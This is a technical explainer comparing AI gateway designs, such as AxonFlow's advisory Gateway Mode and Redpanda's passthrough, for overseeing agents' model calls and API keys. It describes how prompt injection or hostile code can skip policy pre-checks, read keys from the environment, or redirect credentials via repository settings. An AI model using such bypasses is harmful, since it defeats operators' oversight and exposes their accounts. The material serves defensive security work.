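# Gateway modes for AI model access: advisory checks, passthrough with the agent's own key, and injected credentials

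## How a gateway sits between an agent and a model

An AI gateway is a service that checks, records or forwards the calls that software makes to language models and to the tools those models use. Companies run gateways partly for administrative reasons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists central key management, usage tracking, budgets, audit logs and the ability to switch providers without changing code. The spread of AI agents has added a security concern. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or running code, and receives their results. To reach its model over the network, the agent needs a secret key accepted by the provider, which is the company or server that runs the model and charges for its use. Anyone who obtains that key can spend the owner's money.

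A gateway can supervise this access in three ways. It can give advice without being in the path of the agent's calls. It can sit between the agent and the model and apply rules to calls that carry the agent's own key. Or it can keep the real key and add it to each call after the call leaves the agent, so the agent never has the key.

### One call from agent to provider

For example, a developer supplies two values to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a gateway, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*. The first is the base URL, the network address to which Claude Code sends its model requests. This is the provider's address by default, and replacing it with a company gateway's address reroutes those requests without changing the program's code. The second is a credential, which Claude Code puts in an HTTP header, a labelled line sent before the request's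 contents. Depending on the setting, the header is either `Authorization`, with the word "Bearer" before the secret, or `x-api-key`. If the gateway checks the other header, it won't find the key and will return a 401 error.

The body follows the headers and contains a model name, a limit on the length of the answer, and the prompt. The limit is set in tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill text. Anthropic suggests a test request with a limit of one token and a single full stop as the prompt. A successful response is a block of structured text with an identifier and a content field. An error about an unknown model also shows that the credential works, because the gateway must have accepted it before checking the model name.

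When the caller is an agent, the response may contain a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. According to OpenAI, the application sends a prompt with a list of available tools and receives a tool call. The application, not the model, then runs the corresponding code and sends back the output. In OpenAI's example, a question about the weather in Paris, the second request repeats the tool definitions, the original prompt and the model's tool call, and adds the tool's output. An agent may repeat this loop many times in one task. Anything a tool reads, such as a customer record or a configuration file, goes over the network to the provider, often more than once.

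The tool runs with whatever authority the agent has. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, say this matters most for coding agents. Such an agent can run shell commands and install software on a programmer's own computer, where its tool calls run with the programmer's full rights. A gateway on the connection to the model can read a tool call in the response but can't observe what happens next. If the tool contacts GitHub, for example, that request takes a different route unless someone has pointed it through a gateway as well.

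TLS (transport-layer security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, encrypts traffic between two endpoints so that machines in between cannot read it. A gateway that inspects prompts or changes a header therefore has to be an endpoint. It decrypts the agent's traffic, inspects or changes the request, and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, a practice called TLS termination. While the gateway handles a request, it has the prompt, the response and the tool traffic in plaintext, which Xie and colleagues regard as a serious weakness when the gateway's operator is not trustworthy.

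### Why an agent is a poor holder of a key

OpenAI's *API Overview* states that the company's interface accepts "bearer credentials", which can be either API keys or short-lived access tokens. The provider checks that a bearer credential is valid but not that the sender is the customer who received it, so anyone who copies a key can use it. The owner can revoke the key, and OpenAI says that a revocation takes effect within a few seconds, but the owner must first notice the theft. A short-lived token limits the damage even if nobody notices, because it expires automatically.

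OpenAI tells developers to load keys on the server from a key management service or from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This is sensible advice for an ordinary program, because developers write the code in advance and other people can check that it never prints the key. An agent, however, decides what to do while it is running. A shell command that it launches normally inherits its environment, including any key stored there, and nobody has reviewed that command beforehand.

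The agent's decisions also depend on text that strangers may have written. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as text through the same channel, and can't reliably tell which text has authority. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) credit Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the attack against real applications, and cite a benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which none of ten defences proved robust.

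An agent with a key in its environment, an ability to run code and a habit of reading untrusted text thus has all the parts of a leak. Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, a company that sells a credential vault, break the leak into five stages:

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters a message, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. Propagation: copies of it spread into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages.
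3. Trigger: a prompt injection, or an ordinary mistake by the model, leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: the secret's privileges authorize whatever the attacker wants done.
5. Persistence: a long-lived secret goes on working outside the agent and the company that owned it.

This scheme is analytical, and the paper doesn't give frequencies for the stages. It supports the argument that a designer can remove introduction and propagation altogether by keeping the secret out of everything that the model, or code run by the agent, can read. Execution is harder to remove because an agent that holds no secret can still request an operation that its access permits, possibly a destructive one.

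### What a stolen key is worth

The best-documented theft of model access dates from 2024, and the victim staged it. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that intruders had been using leaked cloud keys belonging to the security firm's clients to run models on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from Anthropic and others. None of the clients had switched on the logging of prompts, so nobody knew what the intruders wanted the models for. Permiso built a honeypot, a decoy account with full logging, and on 25 June 2024 put its access key and secret in a file on GitHub. (AWS software signs requests with the secret and does not send it, so this is not a bearer credential in the strict sense. A thief who has both parts can sign just as well.)

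The first attempts to use the key came within minutes. For six weeks, visitors from twelve networks probed the account, and on 5 August one of them began calling models on a large scale. Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful model calls over two days. Nearly all were sexual role-play, some of it involving children, and the pattern suggested that a chat service was running its customers' conversations at the account owner's expense. AWS cut off access about 42 days after the first misuse and about 35 hours after attempts rose into the thousands.

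Krebs on Security (2024) put the bill for the two days at $3,500, most of it for those calls, which came to less than five cents each. AWS told the outlet that the researchers had deliberately ignored basic security practice and that its systems had quickly identified the exposed key. Permiso's own timeline supports the second claim, since it shows that AWS sent a warning on the first day. But the quarantine AWS applied to the key on 1 August did not cover Bedrock. AWS had closed that gap by the time Krebs published in October.

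Model prices and demand for stolen access have both grown since then. Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market of resellers who pool stolen keys behind a single address and sell access at a fraction of the retail price. In cases it handled, thieves added exposed credentials to such a service within minutes, and charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the theft. Palo Alto Networks sells an AI gateway, and its account names neither the victim nor the number of days, so it shows how large a loss can get but is little evidence of the usual size. IBM's *LLMjacking* gives a figure more comparable to the honeypot's. It describes a small startup whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days, more than twenty times what Permiso paid for the same length of time.

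### The same call in three modes

```
Advisory check
  agent --- prompt, for checking ---> gateway
  agent --- prompt + provider key ---------------------------> provider
  agent --- record of the call -----> gateway

Passthrough
  agent --- prompt + provider key --> gateway --- prompt + provider key --> provider

Credential injection
  agent --- prompt + gateway key ---> gateway --- prompt + provider key --> provider
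```

In the advisory mode, the agent's software first sends the prompt to the gateway for a policy check. If the gateway approves, the software calls the provider directly with its own key, then reports the call for the record. The gateway is outside the request path (the components a call must pass through between agent and provider), so it cannot stop a call if the software skips the check or ignores the answer.

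Passthrough puts the gateway on the request path. The base URL points at the gateway, which applies its rules and either refuses the call or forwards it with the agent's own key. If the gateway also needs to identify the calling agent, the request must carry two credentials. In a 2025 version of Anthropic's instructions for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, the developer's Google Cloud token goes in the `Authorization` header and the gateway's own key goes in `Proxy-Authorization`.

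With credential injection, the agent has no provider key. In the version drawn above, it sends a gateway key, often called a virtual key, which only the gateway accepts. According to Xie and colleagues, the gateway then authenticates the caller, selects one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response and records the tokens used. A gateway key is a bearer credential, so a thief can use it, but only at the gateway and within the limits the gateway sets.

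Other versions replace the gateway key with a placeholder, a dummy value put where the software expects a key. Some software can't send requests without one. For example, Anthropic warns that when Claude Code reaches models through Microsoft Foundry, every request fails before it leaves the machine if there is no key.

These modes differ in whether the gateway is on the request path and in who holds the provider key, two distinctions that people often confuse. In Claude Code, the credential can change while the request path stays the same. Anthropic explains that if a developer sets only the base URL, requests go through the gateway but the developer's saved login remains the active credential, and its charges and usage limits apply. If the developer adds a gateway credential, Claude Code stops sending the login with requests, and the bill goes to whoever owns the credential that the gateway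 forwards. Routing all traffic through a gateway in passthrough mode does not secure a company's keys, because a key copied from an agent still works at the provider's own address.

### Seven things that can go wrong

The modes differ in how they deal with seven threats.

1. Theft of the key. Someone copies the provider key out of the agent's environment, files or logs and uses it elsewhere, as happened to Permiso's decoy.
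2. Authorized misuse. The agent does harm through calls that its credential and the gateway's rules both permit. The cause may be a prompt injection or simply a bad decision by the model, and no key needs to leave its place.
3. Calls that go around the gateway. A base URL is a setting, and code that an agent runs can open its own connection to any address that the network allows. Products can bypass a gateway by design, too. Anthropic notes that Claude Code in Slack and on the web always uses the company's own interface and ignores gateway settings, and advises customers whose traffic must stay on the gateway not to enable them. The general remedy is an egress restriction, a network rule that limits which outside addresses a machine can reach.
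4. Sensitive data in prompts. Personal records, source code or passwords reach the provider because a user typed them or a tool fetched them.
5. Overspending. A thief can run up a bill, and so can a legitimate agent stuck in a loop. Unit 42 observes that many providers set no limit on an account's consumption and charge at the end of a billing cycle, so the invoice may be the first warning.
6. Compromise or dishonesty of the gateway. An intruder or a crooked operator can read or alter whatever the gateway decrypts, and a gateway that stores the provider keys of a whole company is an attractive target in its own right.
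7. Gateway outage. When every call must pass through one service, a failure of that service stops every agent behind it. An advisory gateway leaves the choice to the agent's software, which can halt or carry on without a check.

### What vendors mean by "mode"

Vendors' names for gateway modes are a poor guide to how a gateway handles credentials. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* lists two deployment modes, which are named for the direction of traffic and don't indicate who holds the provider key. "Client-to-Agent" covers requests to agents that run on Google's cloud, and "Agent-to-Anywhere" covers requests from those agents to tools, other agents and outside services. Google Cloud also uses "passthrough" for its gateway's most basic function, which is to terminate connections and route them onward, whatever credential they carry.

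AxonFlow, a vendor of policy and audit software for AI calls, gives its products names that are almost the reverse of what a newcomer would expect. AxonFlow's *Choosing Between Proxy Mode and Gateway Mode* uses "Proxy Mode" for the product that sits on the request path. The other product, "Gateway Mode", is an advisory check described in AxonFlow's document of the same name. The application asks for approval, sends the prompt directly to the provider with its own key, bypassing AxonFlow's gateway, and files a record afterwards.

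## AxonFlow: a policy check outside the request path

To use Gateway Mode, a developer adds AxonFlow's SDK (software development kit), a library of ready-made functions, to the application that runs the agent. The developer has to put one function before each model call to request approval and another after it to report the call, so changing a base URL isn't enough to connect a program.

### The three steps

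In the first step, the pre-check, the application sends AxonFlow a token that identifies the user, the prompt text, and the names of any data sources the request draws on, such as a company database. According to AxonFlow, the reply contains a yes or no, the reason for any refusal, the policies the service evaluated, and a filtered version of the data if a policy changed it. It also contains the number of requests left under any rate limit, an expiry time for the approval, and an identifier that ties the decision to the later report.

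If AxonFlow approves the request, the application calls the provider with the same key and in the same way as it would have without AxonFlow. Nothing in the call shows that a check took place.

In the third step, the application reports the provider, the model, the token count, the time taken and a summary of the response. In AxonFlow's sample code, the summary is the first 100 characters of the response. AxonFlow estimates the cost of the call from the reported token count and a price list.

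Most of the policies match patterns. AxonFlow (2025) lists more than 60 built-in ones, including 37 patterns for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. In one of the company's examples, AxonFlow refuses a prompt that contains a command to delete a users table. In another, it approves a prompt that contains a US Social Security number but flags it for redaction. The application still has to send the redacted text. One code sample from December 2025 has a comment about using "approved data", but the code below it sends the provider the user's original prompt, so a developer who copied it would lose any filtering the policy had done. The samples in AxonFlow's separate guides to its Go and Python SDKs send the filtered data.

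The documentation for version 9.5.1 of AxonFlow's Python SDK still shows the same three steps in the same order. Version 11 of the server software adds a decision identifier and a verdict to the pre-check result.

### How much time it saves

AxonFlow recommends Gateway Mode for speed, claiming that it adds 10–20 milliseconds to a call, compared with 50–100 for Proxy Mode, which sits on the request path. But the higher figure is for a server that AxonFlow hosts and the customer reaches over the internet. For a server inside the customer's own cloud network, AxonFlow's documentation page *Proxy Mode* gives 10–20 milliseconds, the same as Gateway Mode, while a table in the company's guide to choosing a mode gives 20–40. One passage also ties the Gateway Mode figure to an optional setting in which the server queues its audit records. By default, the server writes each record to its database before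 it replies.

The pre-check is a network request, so distance to the server adds delay in both modes. AxonFlow's *Go SDK* gives a median request time of about 80 milliseconds over the internet and 3 over a private network, so the server's location probably matters more than the choice of mode. AxonFlow's founder, who posts on the forum Hacker News as saurabhjain1592, wrote in January 2026 that a pre-check usually adds 10 to 15 milliseconds. The founder also wrote that the documented numbers were indicative, applied to simple checks and were no substitute for real benchmarks. The founder agreed that such a delay is usually negligible beside a model's response time, though it matters more when a check comes before a fast tool call.

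Proxy Mode does more than Gateway Mode in exchange for the latency it adds. The application sends a single request to AxonFlow, which applies the policies, adds the provider credentials it holds, forwards the call and records it. AxonFlow can also remove personal data from the response before the application receives it. It can't do this in Gateway Mode, because the provider sends the response directly to the application.

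### Recording without asking, and watching without blocking

AxonFlow's add-on for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that also works as a library inside a program, can either check model calls before they are made or only record them. A wrapper that replaces LiteLLM's own function for calling a model checks each call with AxonFlow first. If a policy requires human approval, the wrapper waits up to five minutes for a decision. A callback, which LiteLLM runs automatically around each call, only sends AxonFlow a record. AxonFlow warns that the callback can't block calls, because LiteLLM discards errors that callbacks raise. A refusal is logged as a warning, and the call goes ahead.

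A logging product can also sit on the request path. With AIR Blackbox (2026), for instance, the developer changes the base URL to send calls through a local proxy, which makes a signed record of each one and, according to its makers, adds about 3 milliseconds. HiveTrace's *Integration Guide* describes a gateway that logs chat requests before and after the model answers and also has an asynchronous monitoring mode. Even a gateway on the request path can keep an incomplete log, as HiveTrace's does, because it forwards requests for embeddings (the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts) without logging them or applying its policies.

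A filter on the request path is effectively advisory if its owner sets it only to observe or flag. Pydantic's *One key in, no keys out* describes a gateway built into Logfire, the company's tracing product. The gateway scans prompts and answers for secrets and personal data, and the customer chooses whether it observes, flags, redacts or blocks. MintMCP's *LLM gateway policy and audit* suggests flagging any request above a certain number of tokens, to catch runaway loops, and sending an alert when usage rises above normal.

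An observing filter has two advantages over Gateway Mode. It reads the traffic itself instead of relying on the application's description, and its owner can make it block traffic by changing a setting. In LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, for example, one option makes the gateway return an error in place of a flagged tool call. Gateway Mode has no such setting because the call never reaches AxonFlow.

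### What an advisory check does well

An advisory check works when the application follows its result, and many failures happen in applications that would follow it. In one of Pydantic's examples, a customer pastes a cloud key into a support chat and the agent sends the whole conversation to the model provider. In another, a coding agent reads a file of secrets and includes the contents in a prompt. Neither example involves an attack. A pre-check could find the secret before it was sent, and the application would stop. A callback would reveal the secret only after the provider had received it, but the owner would at least know to replace the key.

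The reports also help measure usage. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion described tracking each team member's spending on model calls as a constant headache. AxonFlow records the user and workflow for each call, details a company can't recover from a provider's bill if everyone shares one key. The costs are estimates, since they depend on the application's token counts and on AxonFlow's price list being up to date.

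Companies can try out a rule before they enforce it. This helps them catch mistakes, such as a pattern for credit card numbers that also matches order numbers and would block legitimate calls. AxonFlow says that teams usually start in an observe-only mode and turn on blocking once they trust the results. Its server can also run a proposed policy against past traffic and show which requests the policy would have blocked or changed. In version 11, the older SDK function for simulating policies still works, but it uses an engine that no longer makes the decisions. AxonFlow warns that the function's results don't predict what the server will enforce.

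Finally, work can continue when the checker fails. AxonFlow's LiteLLM add-on waits up to five seconds for a response and then, by default, lets the call proceed (it "fails open"). After five failures in a row, it stops contacting the checker for 30 seconds. AxonFlow's *Architecture of the Rust SDK* describes similar behavior in production mode, which is the default. If the SDK can't reach the server, it returns a success to the application with a warning in the error field.

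Failing open keeps a customer-service agent running during an outage, but it also skips the policy check, so an attacker who can cut the connection to AxonFlow can bypass the check. AxonFlow advises customers to change the setting for work where an unapproved call must never proceed. Developers can also decide in code how to handle a failure. In the Go sample for Gateway Mode, a failed pre-check ends the program, while a failed report only prints a warning.

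### Why it cannot bind the application

In Gateway Mode, policy enforcement is automatic only on AxonFlow's server, after the application has asked for a check, although AxonFlow's comparison of its two modes describes it as automatic in both. The provider will accept the application's key whether or not AxonFlow approved the call. Code under an attacker's control can therefore skip the pre-check, ignore a refusal, get approval for a harmless prompt and send a different one, or use an expired approval. If the code also doesn't report the call, AxonFlow has no record that it took place.

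With an agent, an attacker can bypass the developer's pre-check and report without changing the application. For example, a prompt injection could lead a coding agent to run a shell command that skips both by reading the provider key from its environment and contacting the provider directly.

AxonFlow's *LLM Interceptors* describes wrappers meant to make the pre-check and the report harder to forget. A developer puts a wrapper around a provider's client, the object in the program that sends requests to the model, and the wrapper runs both steps on every call made through it. This prevents the common error of adding a new model call without the check. Hostile code can still avoid the check, because it runs in the same process as the wrapper and can create a second client without one. AxonFlow notes that the wrappers may also fail to pass some provider-specific parameters to the policy check.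 It has deprecated the TypeScript version because newer libraries from OpenAI and Anthropic are built in a way that prevents this kind of wrapping.

Traefik Labs argues that guardrails inside a compromised runtime are compromised too. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a gateway that works on network traffic, but the argument is correct for any check that the attacker's code can skip.

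Some approvals depend on the application doing something first, such as redacting a field. In version 11 of AxonFlow's server, an application can declare which of these duties it can carry out, and the server refuses a request if the policy requires one that the application hasn't declared. This should catch an application that was never built to redact anything, but AxonFlow doesn't see the call to the model, so it can't detect an application that declares the ability and then sends the full text.

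The audit log has the same weakness. AxonFlow says its default setting guarantees that every audit record persists. The server tries up to three times to write a record to the database and, if that fails, saves it in a file for later. These steps protect only reports that have reached the server. AxonFlow's comparison lists audit logging in Gateway Mode as "manual", and the company directs customers who need a guaranteed audit trail to Proxy Mode.

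Applications also lose records by accident. One of AxonFlow's samples sends the report without waiting for a reply and prints any error to the console, where it is easy to miss. A program that crashes after the model answers but before sending the report also leaves a gap, and no one can tell from the log alone whether a crash or an attacker caused it.

### Comparing the log with the provider's records

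The provider keeps its own count of usage for billing, which includes calls that an application fails to report. A company can therefore check its audit log against the provider's count. If the provider records 10,000 requests on a key in one day and the audit log has 9,700, the company needs to explain the other 300. Some may date from an outage during which the application failed open, and others may be missing because their reports got lost. The rest could come from code that avoids the check or from a thief using the key elsewhere.

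For this to work, each application needs its own provider key, or at least its own line in the provider's records. Otherwise one team's unreported calls can't be distinguished from another team's usage. The two sets of figures must cover the same hours and count failed and repeated requests the same way. It helps to compare tokens as well as requests, because an application could report every call but understate how many tokens each one used.

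AxonFlow keeps audit records for three days in its free Community edition, 14 days under its free evaluation licence, and up to ten years in the paid edition. By the time a monthly invoice arrives, most of the matching records on either free plan will have gone. Customers on those plans have to copy the records elsewhere before they expire, or compare them with charges more often.

Even a careful comparison of the company's bill with its audit log can miss a data leak. If an attacker's instructions make the agent use the attacker's own key to send company data to a model, the usage appears on the attacker's account, so the company's bill and log still match.

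### What a delay costs

When a check can only raise an alarm, the loss depends on how long it takes someone to act:

money spent before the calls stop = calls per minute × cost per call × minutes until someone acts

An agent stuck in a loop that makes 40 calls a minute at $0.50 each would spend $20 a minute. If someone notices the alert and stops the agent after 10 minutes, the loop has cost $200. If the alert arrives at night and nobody reads it for eight hours, the cost is $9,600. These numbers are illustrative, but the startup in IBM's account lost money even faster, at about $28 a minute, for a total of $82,000 in two days.

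The delay includes the time before the alert goes out and the time a person takes to respond. A system that totals spending once an hour can delay the alert by almost an hour. Ten agents with the same fault would spend ten times as much, or $2,000 in the first ten minutes.

If the loop is an ordinary bug, a pre-check can stop it without anyone having to respond to an alert. The application still checks with AxonFlow before each call, so AxonFlow can refuse once the agent reaches its rate limit, and the application will stop. A callback can't do this because it has no way to refuse a call. Pydantic, which sells a spending cap that blocks requests, argues that only this kind of cap protects the customer. To stop calls that skip the pre-check, such as a thief's, the cap has to be on the request path, where a gateway can refuse the next call.

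## Redpanda AI Gateway: enforcing rules on requests that carry the agent's own key

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, sells a gateway that can refuse calls because it sits on the request path. An administrator creates an entry in the gateway for each provider the company uses, and developers set that entry's web address as their agents' base URL. According to Redpanda's *How AI Gateway Works* (2026), the gateway normally keeps the provider key in a secret store, and the application never receives it. The exception is authorization passthrough, which Redpanda offers for OpenAI, Anthropic and services that use OpenAI's request format, but not for Amazon Bedrock or Google's models.

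Redpanda's *Configure an LLM Provider* explains that an OpenAI or Anthropic entry must use either a stored key or passthrough, and that the gateway rejects an entry with both or neither. An administrator can switch an entry between the two without changing its other settings, so comparing them in this product isolates the effect of who holds the key.

### The headers at each hop

For an OpenAI entry, the credentials travel like this:

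```
Stored key
  agent ---> gateway    Authorization: gateway key or gateway token
  gateway ---> OpenAI   Authorization: provider key from the store

Passthrough
  agent ---> gateway    X-Redpanda-Api-Key: gateway key
                        Authorization: the agent's own provider credential
  gateway ---> OpenAI   Authorization: the agent's own provider credential
```

With a stored key, the agent proves its identity only to the gateway. According to Redpanda's *Connect Your App to AI Gateway*, the agent can do this by sending either a gateway key, which typically lasts for weeks, or a short-lived token that it requests from the gateway's sign-in service.

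In passthrough, the provider credential goes in the `Authorization` header, so the agent identifies itself to the gateway in a second header. If either credential is missing, the gateway returns a 400 error. On an OpenAI entry, the gateway forwards only two of the agent's headers, `Authorization` and one that selects a workspace, so the gateway key never reaches OpenAI.

Redpanda's *Set Up a Self-Managed Agent* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent has its own service account and the gateway attributes spending to the agent by name. The gateway's short-lived tokens don't work in passthrough, so an unattended agent has to use a gateway key, which authenticates as the person who created it. The agent therefore appears in the audit log as that person.

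In passthrough, the agent also has two keys that could be stolen, its own and the gateway's. Redpanda's *rpk ai run claude*, the manual page for a command that starts Claude Code through the gateway, warns that in this mode the gateway key stays in the program's environment, where Claude Code's tools inherit it. The key lasts 30 days by default and has its owner's permissions, so a thief could call models at the company's expense through any stored-key entry open to the owner.

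The open-source proxy agentgateway offers a similar choice. According to agentgateway's *API keys*, an administrator can write the provider key into the configuration (for quick tests only), store it as a secret in the system that runs the proxy, Kubernetes, or turn on passthrough. The sample passthrough request carries only the provider's credential, in the `Authorization` header, so a company that wants to know which agent made a call must identify callers separately. agentgateway recommends passthrough when a shared identity system has already signed the caller in to the provider.

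### What the gateway can refuse

Redpanda attaches most of its rules to the provider entry and describes no exemption for passthrough. The gateway forwards only requests for model calls, embeddings, token counts and lists of available models. It rejects anything else, such as a file upload, a batch job or a change to the account, with a 403 error. Redpanda explains that a stored credential would let such a request act on the company's whole account with the provider, and that the request names no model, so the gateway's other rules would have nothing to check.

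Redpanda tells developers to call the provider directly for these other operations. An agent in passthrough can do this with its own key, so the list of permitted operations restricts only the requests it sends through the gateway. When the gateway stores the provider key instead, the agent has no key to do this with.

The administrator also chooses which models an entry exposes, and the gateway rejects requests for any others. This can prevent agents from using an expensive model or one the company hasn't approved.

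Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes spending caps that reset every day, week or month. Once an agent's recorded spending reaches its cap, the gateway answers its next request with a 429 error, the code that providers use for rate limits. A warning comes earlier, by default at 80% of the cap. Calls still in progress have not been recorded yet, so they can push the total over the cap. Redpanda has no limit on requests per second, minute or day, so an agent stuck in a loop can run as fast as the provider allows until it has used up its budget. agentgateway can limit tokens per user, which would slow the loop earlier.

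A cap may not stop an agent in passthrough. When a personal subscription covers a call, Redpanda records the cost as $0, so the call adds nothing to the budget. This is reasonable because nobody pays for the call separately, but it leaves the subscription's own usage limit to stop an agent stuck in a loop. Caps for individual agents also miss calls made with a gateway key, because they count only calls that carry an agent's identity, and a gateway key carries a person's identity. Redpanda notes that only a budget for the whole provider entry covers these calls.

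The gateway can also check content. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* describes filters for prompt injection, forbidden topics and personal data, which run on a filtering service from Amazon Bedrock. When a company turns on these filters for an OpenAI or Anthropic entry, the gateway sends the text of each prompt and response to Bedrock, so the company's data goes to AWS as well as to the model provider.

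In passthrough, the gateway can redact only the model's answers. If a policy masks email addresses, the gateway can replace each one in an answer with a label, but it refuses a prompt that contains one. This is true for every provider except Bedrock, where the gateway can mask the prompt and send it on, but passthrough isn't available. A support agent in passthrough that includes a customer's email address in a prompt would get no answer until someone removed the address or changed the policy.

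Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* (2026) explains that when a filter blocks a call, a registered agent gets an error, but a caller without an agent identity gets the company's blocking notice as if the model had written it. A developer using Claude Code in passthrough has no agent identity and so gets the notice. The developer will probably understand it, but a script that requests a summary might save the notice as the summary.

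The gateway itself records token counts, response times and the model used for every call, whereas AxonFlow's Gateway Mode relies on the application to report them. By default, Redpanda's gateway also keeps the full text of prompts and responses for new entries. This helps after an incident, but it creates another copy of any secret in a prompt. Redpanda warns that neither turning off recording nor deleting the entry removes text already stored.

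### Checking an answer while it arrives

Many applications ask for a streamed response, in which the provider sends the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The gateway can check the whole prompt before forwarding it, but it has to check a streamed answer in parts. For providers other than Bedrock, Redpanda holds each batch of text until the filter allows it and then passes it to the agent. If a later batch fails the check, the agent receives the blocking notice and the stream ends, but the gateway can't take back the batches it has already sent.

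A filter for forbidden topics, for example, may not detect the topic until the third paragraph, after the agent has received the first two. A pattern that matches only a complete password could also miss one split between two batches, unless the filter keeps some of the previous batch for comparison. Larger batches make both problems less likely but make the agent wait longer.

An unattended agent often doesn't need streaming, since nobody is reading the answer as it arrives. If the developer turns streaming off, the gateway checks the complete answer before delivering any of it.

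Tool results are easier to check because they count as input. The agent sends them back to the model in its next request, so the gateway can check a web page for prompt injections before the model reads it. Redpanda's filter for these attacks runs only on input.

### When a check cannot run

Redpanda's content filters fail closed. If the gateway can't complete a check, for instance because the AWS credentials have expired, it returns a 502 error instead of forwarding the prompt or delivering the answer. Budget checks fail open, so the gateway lets the call through if it can't read the budgets or current spending.

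The difference makes sense because a company can't recover a customer record once it has gone to the wrong place, while a missed budget check costs money, and how much depends on how long the fault lasts. The looping agent in the earlier example, which spent $20 a minute, would spend $1,200 if the gateway couldn't read its budget for an hour. A company that couldn't afford this would want its budget checks to fail closed too, even though a fault in the budget system would then stop every agent.

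An attacker who interrupts the filtering service can stop the company's agents from working but can't get a forbidden prompt past the filter.

If the whole gateway fails, agents that depend on its stored keys have to stop. An agent in passthrough can continue if someone changes its base URL back to the provider's address, because its own credential works there. However, the agent can also avoid the gateway's rules at any other time by calling that address directly.

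### Calls that go around the gateway

Redpanda notes that its filters don't evaluate requests sent directly to the provider. These requests also bypass the model list, the spending caps and the log. In passthrough mode, any code that can read the agent's provider credential can make such a request.

Redpanda's launch command prevents one accidental bypass of the gateway. Claude Code has settings that send its requests to a developer's own Bedrock or Google Cloud account. Redpanda's *Run Claude Code, Codex, and Antigravity CLI through AI Gateway* (2026) explains that in passthrough mode the command can't override these settings if they are in Claude Code's settings file, so it stops with an error that names the setting to remove. This check runs when the session starts and doesn't prevent a later shell command from contacting the provider directly.

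The company can stop that command with an egress restriction that blocks the provider's address on the agent's machine and allows the gateway's. On a server, this takes a few network rules. A laptop is harder, because the rules must still apply when the developer works from home, and Claude Code needs to reach Anthropic's sign-in service to use a subscription. The company also has to give up direct calls for file uploads and similar operations, or move that work to another machine with its own key.

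An egress restriction applies to a machine, so it doesn't stop a thief from using a copy of the key on another computer. To block that copy, the company needs the provider to accept the key only from the gateway's outgoing network address. The gateway needs an outgoing address that the agents don't share. If a whole office reaches the internet through one address, the provider can't tell whether a call came through the gateway or directly from an agent in the office.

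AWS lets customers put a source-address condition in an access policy, and Google Cloud can restrict an API key to listed addresses, but Redpanda doesn't offer passthrough for either company's models. Before relying on address restrictions for OpenAI or Anthropic, a company should confirm that its plan includes them and that they cover the type of credential its agents use. An employer can't set limits on an employee's personal subscription because it doesn't administer the account.

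### A changed base URL

Passthrough requires an agent that will send its provider credential to an address other than the provider's. If an attacker can change that address, the agent will send the credential to the attacker.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point reported a flaw of this kind in Claude Code. A repository can include Claude Code settings that apply to everyone working on the project, and those settings could change the base URL. When a developer opened a malicious repository, Claude Code sent requests with the developer's API key to the attacker's server before the developer had answered whether to trust the folder. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by making Claude Code wait for the answer. Debian's *CVE-2026-21852* lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable.

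Donenfeld and Vanunu found that files stored in an Anthropic workspace belong to the whole workspace. Besides running up a bill, the thief could therefore use one developer's key to read and delete files that colleagues had uploaded, and to add new ones. Redpanda's gateway would block these file operations, but a thief with the key would have no reason to use the gateway.

The fix didn't cover every case. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026) describes tests that the company, another security vendor, ran in July 2026 on versions up to 2.1.220. Claude Code still used a base URL from a repository's settings if the developer had already trusted the folder or one that contained it, and it didn't show the trust question again when the settings changed. In scripted runs, which never show that question, it used the setting even in a new folder.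 The leaked credential was the developer's sign-in token, which can run models and upload files in the developer's name but can't create new API keys.

Anthropic rated the report "Informative". It argued that a command-line program is supposed to read the environment it starts in, and that anyone who can change that environment already controls the machine. Backslash Security accepts this argument for environment variables. The argument is much weaker for a repository's settings file, because a contributor can change the file without access to the victim's computer.

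Backslash Security recommends that tools ask for permission, and show the destination, before they send a credential to an address other than the default. A developer using passthrough could then approve the company's gateway once and treat any later request as a warning. Until tools make this change, teams can review changes to settings files as carefully as changes to code, and give automated jobs a more limited credential. For example, Anthropic's server blocked the token it issues for automation from accessing the page that manages account keys.

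Egress restrictions also help here. Backslash Security warns that they fail if the attacker controls a server on an allowed host, but an agent that needs to reach only the gateway and a few tools can have a short allowlist.

Redpanda protects the credential between the gateway and the provider. The administrator sets the provider's address, and in passthrough the gateway refuses to follow a redirect to another host, so a redirect can't carry the credential elsewhere. Redpanda doesn't control where the agent first sends its request.

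With a stored key, a redirected request would expose only the gateway key or token, which is useless to an attacker who can't reach the gateway over the network. Redpanda offers private environments whose gateway address works only inside the customer's network.

### Keys from an account the company does not own

A proxy that forwards any valid key can send company data to someone else's account. Redpanda's gateway checks the gateway key, but Redpanda describes no check on whose account the provider credential belongs to. Without one, the gateway would forward confidential files sent under an attacker's key, the kind of leak described for AxonFlow. If the provider lets account owners read past requests, the attacker can then retrieve the files.

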